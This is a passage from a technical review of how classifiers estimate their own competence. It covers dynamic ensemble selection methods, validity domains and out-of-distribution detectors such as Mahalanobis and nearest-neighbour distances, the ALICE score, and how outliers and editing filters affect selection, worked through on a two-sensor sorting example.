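The 2021 paper also tries a different source of randomness, training each type of classifier on 31 random resamples of the training data and measuring how many of the resulting versions label an example correctly. On 67 data sets, this approach ranked ahead of two earlier randomized models on almost all eight quality measures. But it estimates how reliable the learning method is at a given point, and the particular classifier in the ensemble may be wrong there even if most other versions are right.

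Removing members with low scores can also waste information. If a member often labels class 3 examples as class 2, its answer "2" is evidence for class 3. The 2016 method uses this information by recording how often each answer goes with each true class in the area around each input. It was about as accurate as methods that remove weak members, and it did best in tests where the system was told after each answer whether it was right.

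### Regions fixed in training

Searching the selection set for every input takes time. An alternative is to work out in advance where each member does well, as Rastrigin and Érenshtein did in the 1970s.

Ludmila Kuncheva's clustering-and-selection method divides the labelled examples into clusters and finds the most accurate ensemble member in each. To label a new input, the system finds the nearest cluster centre and uses that cluster's best member, so it only has to measure the distance to a few centres. The method's weakness is that a member's competence may change within a cluster, since clusters reflect where the inputs lie. According to *Dynamic Ensemble Selection Using Fuzzy Hyperboxes* (Davtalab, Cruz and Sabourin, 2022), clustering methods are significantly less accurate than those that search for neighbours.

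The FH-DES method draws separate regions for each ensemble member. The regions are hyperboxes, which are rectangles extended to any number of features, so two opposite corners define each one. One version marks areas of incompetence by building boxes around the examples in the selection set that the member labels wrongly. For each of these examples, the system uses an existing box if it contains the example or can stretch to include it without exceeding a maximum size. Otherwise it starts a new box. The other version marks areas of competence by building boxes around the correctly labelled examples.

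The boxes are "fuzzy", meaning that an input belongs to a box with degree 1 if it is inside, and with a lower degree the farther outside it is. For each member, FH-DES averages the two highest degrees among its boxes. The member's score is this average if the boxes mark areas of competence, or 1 minus the average if they mark areas of incompetence. Members that score at least 99% of the best score then take part in a weighted vote.

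Davtalab and colleagues tested FH-DES on 30 data sets with ensembles of 100 perceptrons, simple classifiers with a straight decision boundary. FH-DES averaged 81.9% accuracy with areas of incompetence and 81.4% with areas of competence, compared with 81.8% for META-DES and 81.4% for overall local accuracy. They explain the advantage of the incompetence boxes by noting that most errors occur near the border between classes, so boxes built from errors are concentrated where the choice of member matters most. The differences in accuracy are small, and speed is the more important benefit. With a selection set of 900,000 sensor readings, FH-DES needed only 4,392 boxes for all 100 members.

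This saving reduced accuracy. As the selection set grew from 1,000 to 900,000 readings, META-DES's accuracy rose from 97.7% to 98.9%, while FH-DES's fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. A likely reason is that a box covers everything between the errors at its edges, including any examples that the member labels correctly. More data bring more errors, which can add or enlarge boxes but never shrink them. A neighbour search becomes more precise with more data because the neighbours are closer to the input.

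### Comparison with nearest neighbours

Once the system has found an input's neighbours, it could simply give the input their most common label. To find out whether selection improves on this, Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, compared 18 selection methods with nearest-neighbour classifiers on 30 data sets. Each ensemble consisted of 100 perceptrons trained on random resamples of the data. The methods that search for neighbours used k = 7, as did the main nearest-neighbour classifier, 7-NN. The averages over all 30 data sets include:

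| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| META-DES.Oracle | 83.9% |
| META-DES | 83.2% |
| Randomized reference classifier | 82.1% |
| KNORA-Union | 81.7% |
| KNORA-Eliminate | 80.4% |
| Overall local accuracy | 79.9% |
| Local class accuracy | 79.6% |
| Selection by clusters | 78.5% |
| 7-NN | 77.4% |
| 1-NN (nearest neighbour only) | 76.6% |

Only one of the 18 selection methods had a lower average accuracy than 7-NN, and by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sixteen beat 7-NN on more data sets than chance would explain, at the 5% significance level. The eight most accurate methods all let several members vote. The ten methods that do this averaged 81.4% accuracy, against 79.1% for the eight that follow a single member.

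The comparison leaves out a plain majority vote of the same 100 perceptrons, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from selection. KNORA-Union is the closest to a plain vote, since it excludes only the members that are wrong about every neighbour, and it did better than the much stricter KNORA-Eliminate. Combining many perceptrons may therefore account for a good part of the gain over 7-NN, although META-DES and its successor did better still.

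Cruz and colleagues also sorted the test points by how many of their seven nearest neighbours belonged to a different class. For points with at most two such neighbours, 7-NN was more accurate than the six best selection methods. For points with five, 7-NN was right about 5% of the time, while the three best selection methods for such points, META-DES, META-DES.Oracle and KNORA-Union, were right more than half the time. For points with six or seven, 7-NN was never right.

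7-NN fails on the hard points almost entirely because of how the researchers defined them. If five of the seven neighbours have the wrong label and there are only two classes, a vote among those neighbours must be wrong. 7-NN could still get 5% right because it also searched the training data, so its neighbours were not exactly the same, and because some problems had more than two classes. The more informative result is that selection was right about so many of these points.

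Overall local accuracy uses the neighbours' labels differently from k-NN. In the table with M1, M2 and M3, four of the seven neighbours belong to class B, so 7-NN labels the input B. Overall local accuracy uses the same seven labels to measure how accurate each member is on the neighbours, and M1 misclassifies only one of them. M1 labels the input A. Its boundary reflects training examples from a much wider area, so it can capture a trend that seven neighbours are too few to show.

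This works only if the ensemble has a member whose decision boundary passes through the neighbourhood in roughly the right place. A member like M3, which labels everything nearby B, can score no higher than the share of neighbours labelled B. Cruz and colleagues found that whenever selection classified a hard point correctly, at least one member's boundary crossed the neighbourhood. For easy points, the neighbours' labels are enough to determine the class, and using a perceptron with a slightly misplaced boundary can only add errors.

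This suggests using nearest neighbours for easy inputs and selection for hard ones. But Cruz and colleagues measured difficulty by comparing an input's label with its neighbours' labels, and the system does not have the label of a new input. Souza and colleagues therefore use the difficulty of the neighbours instead. If all the neighbours are easy, the system gives the input their most common label. If any is hard, it trains new linear classifiers around the input and selects among those. In tests on 20 data sets, this was significantly more accurate than selecting from an ensemble trained in the usual way on resampled data.

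### Inputs far from every labelled example

A search for the k nearest examples always returns k of them, however far away they are. Suppose the sorting machine from the first section now uses a selection set of 1,000 parts and an ensemble whose members have slightly different boundaries near x1 = 2. When the first sensor sticks at 12, the seven nearest examples are class B parts with readings mostly between 6 and 7. Every member labels all seven correctly, so each scores 7/7 on both overall local accuracy and local class accuracy. KNORA-Eliminate keeps every member, and KNORA-Union gives each one seven votes. The members all label the part B, but half of the parts arriving with this reading are class A.

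An ordinary part with a reading of 1.9 has neighbours of both classes, and the members get only about 60% to 65% of them right. The estimated competence is therefore much higher for the faulty reading than for the ordinary one. The faulty reading's neighbours are evidence that the members are reliable for readings between 6 and 7, but not for a reading of 12.

The more elaborate methods have the same weakness. For the faulty reading of 12, META-DES receives perfect results on the neighbours and on the examples with similar output profiles, and a large distance from the decision boundary, all of which suggest a competent member. The weighted average that extends the randomized reference classifier's scores uses distance only to compare the examples with one another. An example at 7 is five units from the reading and one at 6 is six units away, so their weights are exp(−25) and exp(−36). Both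 weights are tiny because the examples are far away, but dividing by the sum of the weights leaves only their relative sizes. The first example has about 60,000 times the weight of the second, so the score depends almost entirely on the nearest example and is close to 1.

If the boxes in FH-DES mark areas of incompetence, an input far from all of them gets a score near 1 for every member, as if the whole ensemble were competent. If the boxes mark areas of competence, such an input gets scores near 0, which could be a useful reason to abstain. But FH-DES compares each member only with the best one, so it still produces a label when all the scores are poor.

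A system could detect the stuck sensor by checking how far away the neighbours are, although distances become harder to interpret with many features. Neither distance nor the members' scores would reveal the class C parts described earlier, because the members correctly label nearly all of the examples around those parts.

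## Finding the boundary from distance and density

Dynamic selection relies on an input's nearest labelled examples even if they are far away. Other methods measure how far the input lies from the training data, or how densely training examples surround it, and treat the classifier as unreliable when the distance is too large or the density too low.

### Five regions for the sorting machine

Suppose the machine's training data consist of 1,000 parts, half from each class. The point (0, 30), which the classifier labels A with 98.2% confidence, is a useful test case.

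Several of the simplest regions are common in engineering design, where a program searches for the input with the best predicted result, such as the concrete mixture predicted to be strongest. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, explain that such a search can end far from the training data, where predictions are poor, and review ways to confine it to a "validity domain" near the data.

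The simplest is a bounding box. It contains x if each feature x_j lies within the range of the training examples:

min_i x_ij ≤ x_j ≤ max_i x_ij for every feature j.

For the sorting machine, the box runs from about −3 to 7 on the first reading and from about −3.2 to 3.2 on the second, so the input (0, 30) is outside it. The box includes its corners, although they usually contain no data.

The convex hull cuts off these corners. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples,

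Σ α_i x_i, with every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i = 1.

In a plane, the convex hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull excludes (0, 30) because no average of the second readings can exceed the largest of them. It includes everything between the clusters, even if they are far apart with no points between them. An enlarged version adds all points within a chosen distance of the hull.

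A one-class support vector machine can follow the data more closely. It accepts x if

Σ α_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) + b ≥ 0,

where the x_i are training examples that the learning procedure selects, with positive weights α_i and a negative constant b. Each selected example contributes a bump that fades with distance, at a rate set by γ. The region can bend around the data or break into separate islands. The training example nearest to (0, 30) is about 27 units away, so with γ = 0.5 every bump is smaller than 10^-150 there. The sum cannot make up for b, and the method rejects the point.

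The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from each class, relative to how much the examples vary. Its square is

d_c(x)² = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the examples spread around their class means. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the examples vary widely. The method accepts x if the smallest of these distances is below a threshold, so its region is a set of ellipses, one around each class mean. In the sorting example the ellipses are circles. A threshold of about 5.6 on the squared distance accepts 95% of ordinary parts, while (0, 30) has a squared distance of 900.

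Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, make no assumption about the shape of the classes. They accept an input if its distance to the k-th nearest training example is below a threshold, which they also typically set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The accepted region surrounds the dense areas of the data. The distance to the 7th nearest example (k = 7) is between 27 and 28 for (0, 30) and less than 1 for most ordinary parts.

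When applied to the two sensor readings, all five methods reject (0, 30). They also reject the faulty reading at (12, 0), where the classifier is right half the time, and the new supplier's parts at (−6, 0), where it is always right. They all accept (2, 0), a point on the decision boundary where any label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Sun and colleagues apply their rule to the features that a network has learned rather than to raw inputs, and this can reverse the result. The sorting classifier's only learned feature is its score, which is the same at (0, 30) as at the centre of class A. Any distance based on that score therefore makes (0, 30) look like a typical class A part.

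### The convex hull in high dimension

With 1,000 training examples and two features, about 99% of new parts from the same source fall inside the convex hull of the examples, but with hundreds of features almost none do. An input lies inside the hull only if, in every direction, at least one training example lies as far out as the input. Adding features adds directions that are nearly independent of the others, so with hundreds of features a new input is almost sure to lie farther out than every training example in at least one direction.

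*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) supports this with a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose N points are drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside their convex hull tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10^13 examples, far more than any labelled image collection contains.

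Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which do not fill a ball evenly. They used a network pre-trained on ImageNet to compute 512 features for each image, then kept a random few of them. With 10 features, 92% of the CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 21% did, and with 30, none did. For ImageNet, with a million training images, the figures were 90%, 26% and 1%. With 30 features, then, a system that abstained outside the hull would abstain on nearly every image. Networks classify many of these images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull is not a sign that a classifier will fail.

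*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that when data have many underlying dimensions, a model has to work outside the hull even on new inputs from the training distribution. A bounding box has the same problem, but it grows more slowly with the number of dimensions because the box checks only one direction per feature. A new example falls outside the range of 1,000 others on a given feature with probability 2/1,001. With 768 independent features, it stays within every range only about 22% of the time.

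Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the true dimension is lower than the number of features. Small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 had 128 features in their last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these features into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in the compressed space the vast majority of test images fell inside the training hull.

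One objection to this part of the reply is that whether a point lies inside a hull depends on the coordinates. Balestriero and colleagues had tested eight popular compression methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but after compression many appeared to lie inside. Nonlinear compression can therefore move points into the hull without making them any easier to classify.

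Bonnasse-Gahot's more important result for competence is that distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network was right better than hull membership did. The two could be compared because, with 16 numbers instead of eight, about half the test images lay inside the hull. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to an example were likely to be classified correctly. The same relation between distance and accuracy appeared in the original 128 features, so it did not depend on the compression. It did not hold for some distance measures in the weakest networks, which did poorly on CIFAR-10.

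*Over-parameterization* (2022) is consistent with both positions. It found that test images fall outside the training hull even in a space of 64 features, but only to a limited extent. If most ordinary inputs are only slightly outside, the enlarged hull, which adds a margin, may still be useful, although its user must choose the margin's width.

### Distances between learned features

Detection methods for image classifiers now mostly measure distance between learned features. Researchers usually test a method by setting its threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counting how many unfamiliar images it accepts. Sun and colleagues ran this test on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using five other collections as the unfamiliar images. A detector based on the distance to the k-th neighbour accepted 29.2% of the unfamiliar images, and one based on the Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.9%.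 But the Mahalanobis detector accepted far fewer images of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and far more photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have the same spread. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test and found that the features in their network did not have this shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the problem to the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In a bell-shaped cloud with a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors have about the same length, but in many real networks the lengths vary widely within and between classes.

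In such networks, an image whose features are small gets a small Mahalanobis distance whatever it shows. Plain black or single-colour images often produce small features, so the method accepts some obviously meaningless inputs. To fix this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its Euclidean length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. In tests of one ImageNet model on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the original method accepted at least a tenth of the images for 10 kinds, and the modified method did so for none.

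They then tested 44 ImageNet models on five collections of unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 42.5% of these images on average. Dividing by length reduced this to 34.9%, with an improvement in all but three models. The distance to the k-th neighbour accepted an average of 48.9% on the same models, so Sun and colleagues' ranking did not hold for them. Plain confidence accepted an average of 52.7%.

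Dividing by length works only where direction carries the information. Applied to the raw readings of the sorting machine, it would turn (0, 30) into (0, 1). The system would accept this point because class A parts surround the origin, so many of them point in nearly the same direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide by the length raised to a power β, which allows a compromise. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Müller and Hein's version. Choosing β from the geometry of the familiar data typically did better than using a fixed value. They also found that the performance of Mahalanobis methods varies greatly with a network's pre-training and fine-tuning.

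The choice of network layer for measuring distance also matters. Some systems combine distances from several layers, using weights learned from examples of unfamiliar inputs. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), such weights are often tied to those examples and may not work for other kinds of unfamiliar input.

No choice of distance helps if the features do not contain the relevant difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, just as (0, 30) and (0, 0) coincide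 for the sorting classifier.

Features can also capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs but mix it with irrelevant information. Li and colleagues selected the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a given unfamiliar collection, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This improved the distance's ranking of inputs by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that suited one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, and an engineer does not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

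*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that these methods easily detect out-of-distribution inputs far from the training data but often accept those near it. The paper attributes this partly to extreme examples in the training data, which the next section discusses.

Most of these tests check whether an input is unfamiliar, but a classifier also makes mistakes on familiar inputs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 scores separately on detecting unfamiliar images and on detecting errors on ordinary test images. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at detecting errors in every type of network they tried. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network. In convolutional networks trained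 from scratch, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less like the training data. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an input's features lay outside the main directions of the training data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict from a network's geometry which scores would suit it, without using any unfamiliar images. They trained the predictor on one type of convolutional network and used it to choose a shortlist of scores for another. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best available than any single fixed score did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%. But with ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

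### ALICE

If class probabilities are better at finding ordinary errors and distance is often better at finding unfamiliar inputs, a competence score should use both. *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) combines them in the ALICE score, which estimates the probability that a classifier's output is good enough.

The user decides what "good enough" means by choosing an error function E, which measures how far the output is from the true label, an error tolerance δ and a risk threshold ε. The classifier is δ-ε competent at x if

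P(E < δ | x) > ε.

If E is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, any δ between 0 and 1 gives the definition of competence from the first section, with ε as the level. E can also be cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. With δ = 0.5, the output is then good enough only if that probability exceeds exp(−0.5), or about 61%. If the true class is missing from the classifier's list, E is infinite and no tolerance makes the output good enough.

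The derivation starts by considering each class j that might be the true one:

P(E < δ | x) = Σ_j P(E < δ | j, x) P(j | x).

Classes missing from the list contribute nothing because their error is infinite, so the sum needs to cover only the listed classes. Now let D be the event that x comes from the training distribution. Each input either does or does not, so the probability splits into two terms:

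P(D | x) Σ_j P(E < δ | j, x, D) P(j | x, D)
+ P(not D | x) Σ_j P(E < δ | j, x, not D) P(j | x, not D).

The second line is the classifier's chance of giving a good enough output on an out-of-distribution input. Rajendran and LeVine argue that training data from one distribution cannot show how the classifier will do on another, and set this line to zero. Since it cannot be negative, what remains is a lower bound:

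P(E < δ | x) ≥ P(D | x) Σ_j P(E < δ | j, x) P(j | x, D).

ALICE's developers would rather underestimate a competent classifier than trust an incompetent one. The bound holds for the true probabilities, but ALICE has to estimate them, and an estimate can still be too high.

To estimate P(D | x), ALICE fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training examples that the classifier assigns to each class, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from x to each distribution. For each class, it then finds the share of the training examples that lie farther from the distribution than x does. The estimate is the largest of these shares.

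The factor P(E < δ | j, x) does not have to be learned. If the true class were j, the error would follow from the classifier's output, so the factor is 1 if that error is below δ and 0 otherwise. To estimate P(j | x, D), ALICE trains a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, on the features from one layer of the network and uses its class probabilities. Rajendran and LeVine got the best results with the layer just before the output.

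Take a part at (1, 0), which the sorting classifier labels A, and count only right and wrong labels. The part is one unit from the centre of class A. About 61% of class A parts and practically all class B parts lie farther from that centre, which makes about 80% of the training data. The share for class B is smaller, so P(D | x) is 0.80. A well-trained second classifier gives A a probability of 0.98 and B 0.02. The error would be 0 if the part were A and 1 if it were B, so the score is

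0.80 × (1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02) = 0.79.

With a risk threshold of 0.75, the classifier counts as competent at this point. With a threshold of 0.9 it does not, although its actual competence there is 0.98. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

| Input | P(D \| x) | Second classifier's probability for the label | ALICE score | Actual competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
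| (1.9, 0) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| (12, 0), faulty sensor | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| (−6, 0), new supplier | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| (0, 30) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | unknown |

All five distance methods would accept the part near the decision boundary, but ALICE gives it a low score. The new supplier's parts score close to zero because ALICE sets competence to zero for out-of-distribution inputs.

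The scores at (1, 0) and (1.9, 0) are too low for a different reason. The estimate of P(D | x) is the share of examples less typical than x. This share falls steadily as an input moves away from the centre of its class, even if the input certainly comes from the training distribution.

These figures use the raw readings. If ALICE used the sorting classifier's single learned feature instead, (0, 30) would score close to 1, like the centre of class A.

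### What the tests of ALICE measured

To test ALICE on unfamiliar inputs, Rajendran and LeVine trained a network on CIFAR-10 and mixed the CIFAR-10 test photographs with pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They counted the network as competent on every CIFAR-10 image and incompetent on every house number. They compared ALICE with softmax confidence and with Trust Score, another measure based on distances to the classes.

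The result is an average precision. It is calculated by ranking all the images by score and finding, at each image where the network counts as competent, the share of such images from the top of the list to that point. The average of these shares is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of CIFAR-10 images in the mixture for a random one.

| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | ALICE | Trust Score | Softmax | ALICE without P(D \| x) |
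|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 0.868 | 0.518 | 0.458 | 0.100 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.970 | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.500 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.900 |

ALICE had the best ranking in every mixture, by the widest margin when most images were house numbers. Without the factor P(D | x), it did no better than chance. That result follows from the error function Rajendran and LeVine used, though they take the result as evidence that the factor is necessary. The error is 0 when the true label is on the classifier's list and 1 otherwise, so P(E < δ | j, x) is 1 for every listed class. The sum in the formula then adds up the second classifier's probabilities, which always total 1. The score without P(D | x) is therefore the same for every image, and the full score is P(D | x), so the test measures how well a Mahalanobis distance separates photographs of animals and vehicles from house numbers.

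The test does not check whether the network's answers are right. If the network labels a CIFAR-10 cat as a dog, the test still counts it as competent, because "cat" is on the list. The test also leaves out milder shifts, such as blurred photographs or animals in unusual surroundings. With those images, every true label would be on the list, but the network would label some correctly and others incorrectly, and a useful score would have to tell them apart.

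Other experiments did measure the quality of the answers, on inputs from the training distribution. For a well-trained network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ALICE had an average precision of 0.978 and softmax 0.975, with cross-entropy as the error. For an overtrained network with 28% accuracy, ALICE reached 0.738 and softmax 0.659. The gap was largest for a small network for handwritten digits that had trained for a single step and was right 12% of the time. ALICE scored 0.999, Trust Score 0.505 and softmax 0.049.

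A likely reason for this gap is ALICE's second classifier. If it is much more accurate than the network, it can identify the network's few good outputs by checking which ones agree with its own. But an engineer with such a classifier could use its labels instead of the network's.

When Rajendran and LeVine counted only right and wrong labels, ALICE had less of an advantage. On the digits, Trust Score was slightly better than ALICE for four of the seven classifiers they tried and equal for two. ALICE was far better for the seventh, a support vector machine with 15% accuracy, scoring 0.983 to Trust Score's 0.106.

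They also checked whether the scores can be read as probabilities, by sorting images into ten groups by score and measuring how often the network was competent in each group. The proportions roughly matched the scores at several stages of training. A good ranking alone would not be enough to set a risk threshold such as 0.9, which is meaningful only if the scores are close to real probabilities. The check covered only familiar images, so it does not show that the scores still match the proportions when the inputs change.

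In *Parce*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) later used the same product to guide a vehicle in a simulated lunar landscape. They take the probability of a correct label directly from the network's softmax output. To estimate whether an image is familiar, they train an autoencoder on the same training data. This second network compresses images and rebuilds them, and an image it rebuilds badly is probably unfamiliar. Their score was close to 1 for nearly all correctly classified images, between 0.3 and 1 for nearly all misclassified familiar ones, and below 0.3 for most unfamiliar ones.

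Scores for misclassified images ranged widely, so many errors still received high scores. Compared with twelve existing methods, the score was much better at recognising unfamiliar images but only about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Recognising unfamiliar things was more useful for the vehicle. Pohland and Tomlin also scored separate regions of each image, and a vehicle that avoided low-scoring regions had far fewer collisions with obstacles missing from its training data, such as astronauts and equipment.

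## How outliers at the edge cause errors

An outlier is an example that is far from the rest of its class, or whose label differs from those of nearby examples. Some outliers come from mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong label, and others are rare but genuine cases. A single outlier among a thousand examples hardly moves the sorting machine's decision boundary. If training puts the boundary midway between the two class averages, one class B example with a first reading of −2.3 shifts it by about 0.006.

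The competence boundary is more sensitive to outliers. The methods in the last two sections assess an input using a few labelled examples near it or the outermost examples of a class, and one outlier can change either set a great deal.

### A stray example that stretches the region

Suppose someone enters a second reading of 1.0 as 10, which puts a class A example at (0, 10) in the training data. The system accepts an input that lies inside the convex hull of either class and abstains otherwise. The hull of class A now includes the point (0, 5), halfway between the outlier and the centre of the class, although the nearest example is about two units away. If the other class A examples fill a circle of radius 3, the outlier enlarges the hull's area by about 60%, and the added area contains no other examples.

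The classifier ignores the second reading, so its 98.2% confidence at (0, 5) gives no warning either. If an electrical fault makes parts of both classes read (0, 5), the system labels them all A and gets about half wrong. It would have abstained on all of them without the stray.

Methods that depend on many examples are less sensitive to a stray example. The stray raises the variance of the second reading by about a tenth, which lowers the squared Mahalanobis distance of (0, 5) from 25 to about 22.5. This is still above the threshold of 5.6, so the method rejects the point. A rule based on the distance to the nearest example accepts inputs very close to the stray, such as (0, 9.9), but a rule based on the seventh nearest example rejects them because the other six are far away.

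### A stray label that picks the wrong member

Suppose the selection set contains an example labelled B at (−2.3, 0). This point is at the edge of cluster A, farther from its centre than about 93% of class A parts. A class A part then arrives with the readings (−2, 0). Its seven nearest neighbours are six class A examples and the class B example.

The ensemble has three members. Two are plain classifiers with a boundary near x1 = 2, and they label everything in this area as A. The third is overfitted, meaning it learned chance details in its training data as if they were general rules. It labels a small pocket around the stray B as B, and the new part falls inside that pocket.

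| Member | Six A neighbours | Stray labelled B | Score | Label for the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 | all right | wrong | 6/7 | A |
| Plain 2 | all right | wrong | 6/7 | A |
| Overfitted | all right | right | 7/7 | B |

KNORA-Eliminate keeps only members that classify every neighbour correctly, so only the overfitted member votes, and the system mislabels the part. Overall local accuracy also selects this member. Local class accuracy selects it too, because it labels only one neighbour as B, and that label is correct. KNORA-Union gives the correct answer by 12 votes to 7, and a simple majority vote is also correct. Adding more plain members would not help KNORA-Eliminate, since one overfitted member could outweigh a hundred of them.

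The overfitted member did not train on the selection set, so it cannot have learned the pocket from this stray. But its training data may contain a similar error, especially if the same inspector or faulty instrument produced both. When data are scarce, engineers sometimes use the training examples for selection too, and then a member may have learned the stray itself.

Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2018), in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, found errors of this kind on an artificial data set with two banana-shaped classes. KNORA-Eliminate mislabelled some inputs well inside their own class because an example of the other class was among them. The researchers explain that an ensemble member that classifies such an example correctly has probably overfitted there.

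### Editing the selection set

The edited nearest neighbour filter, which Dennis Wilson described in 1972, finds the k nearest neighbours of each example and deletes the example if their most common label differs from its own. With k = 3, the filter deletes the stray at (−2.3, 0) because its three nearest neighbours are all in class A.

The next nearest class A example then takes the stray's place among the part's seven neighbours. Both plain members now score 7/7. The overfitted member does too, because its pocket no longer contains any labelled examples to test it on. KNORA-Eliminate keeps all three members, and they correctly label the part A by two votes to one. Under overall local accuracy the three members tie, so the label depends on the tie-breaking rule. Filtering has removed the overfitted member's advantage, but two such members would still outvote one plain member.

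The filter also deletes many correct examples where the classes overlap. Near x1 = 1.9, about 60% of the parts are class A and 40% are class B. The filter keeps an example if at least two of its three neighbours share its class, which has a probability of about 0.65 for an A example and 0.35 for a B example. This raises the share of A among the remaining examples from 60% to about 73%. A member that labels them all A then has an estimated competence of 0.73, although it still mislabels about 40% of the parts. This matters little for choosing between members, since the filter raises all their scores, but it can cause errors in a system that uses the same scores to decide when to abstain.

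Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *Analyzing different prototype selection techniques for dynamic classifier and ensemble selection*, tested six filters for cleaning the selection set. They compared each filter with the uncleaned set in 180 cases, combining 30 data sets with six selection methods. The edited nearest neighbour filter improved accuracy in 124 cases. The best filter improved it in 140 and used a relative neighbourhood graph, which connects two examples if no third is closer to both than they are to each other. The filter deletes an example if most of those connected to it belong to another class.

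Each of these two filters deleted about a fifth of the examples. That is probably far more than the number of labelling errors. It is close to the error rate of nearest-neighbour classifiers on such data, as expected, because the filters delete examples that their neighbours would misclassify. Two other filters, which search for a small set of examples that keeps a nearest-neighbour classifier accurate, deleted more than 96% and made selection worse. On some data sets they left only three examples, too few to compare a hundred ensemble members. Several accuracies in the paper also appear to be copying errors, because they are identical for two data sets, down to the standard deviations, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the results for individual data sets.

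### Adaptive distance and the DES-FA experiments

A filter may miss a stray. The DES-FA method of Cruz and colleagues, first presented in 2011, therefore combines the edited nearest neighbour filter with an "adaptive distance" that makes remaining strays less likely to count as neighbours. It then applies KNORA-Eliminate. For each example x_i in the selection set, let R_i be the distance to the nearest example of a different class. The adaptive distance from an input x is

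d(x, x_i) / R_i.

An example deep inside its own class has a large R_i, so it is treated as closer to the input, while an outlier among examples of another class has a small R_i and is treated as farther away.

But the stray also reduces R_i for the correct examples around it. In this table the input is again (−2, 0), and the filter has not yet removed the stray:

| Example | Label | Distance to input | Distance to nearest other class | Adaptive distance |
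|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.3, 0), the stray | B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| (−2.3, 0.2) | A | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| (−1.6, 0) | A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The stray drops out of the seven nearest because many class A examples have a smaller adaptive distance. The correct example at (−2.3, 0.2) also drops out. Without the stray, that example's nearest class B example would be more than three units away and its adaptive distance would be about 0.1. The correct example closest to a stray always has an R_i no larger than the stray's, so the method penalises that example at least as heavily as the stray.

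Near a real border between classes, every example has a small R_i, so the neighbourhood shifts towards the interior of the classes. This lowers the risk from outliers but makes the neighbours less useful for choosing the best ensemble member, because almost every member classifies interior examples correctly.

Cruz and colleagues tested DES-FA on nine data sets with ensembles of ten perceptrons. Plain KNORA-Eliminate was less accurate than a vote of all ten members on five of the nine, so selection was often doing harm. The table gives accuracy in percent for four data sets, with averages over all nine in the last row:

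| Data set | KNORA-Eliminate | With adaptive distance only | DES-FA, k = 1 | DES-FA, k = 3 | DES-FA, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 73.2 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Image Segmentation | 59.1 | 66.2 | 88.7 | 63.9 | 80.5 |
| Optical Digits | 79.3 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 82.8 |
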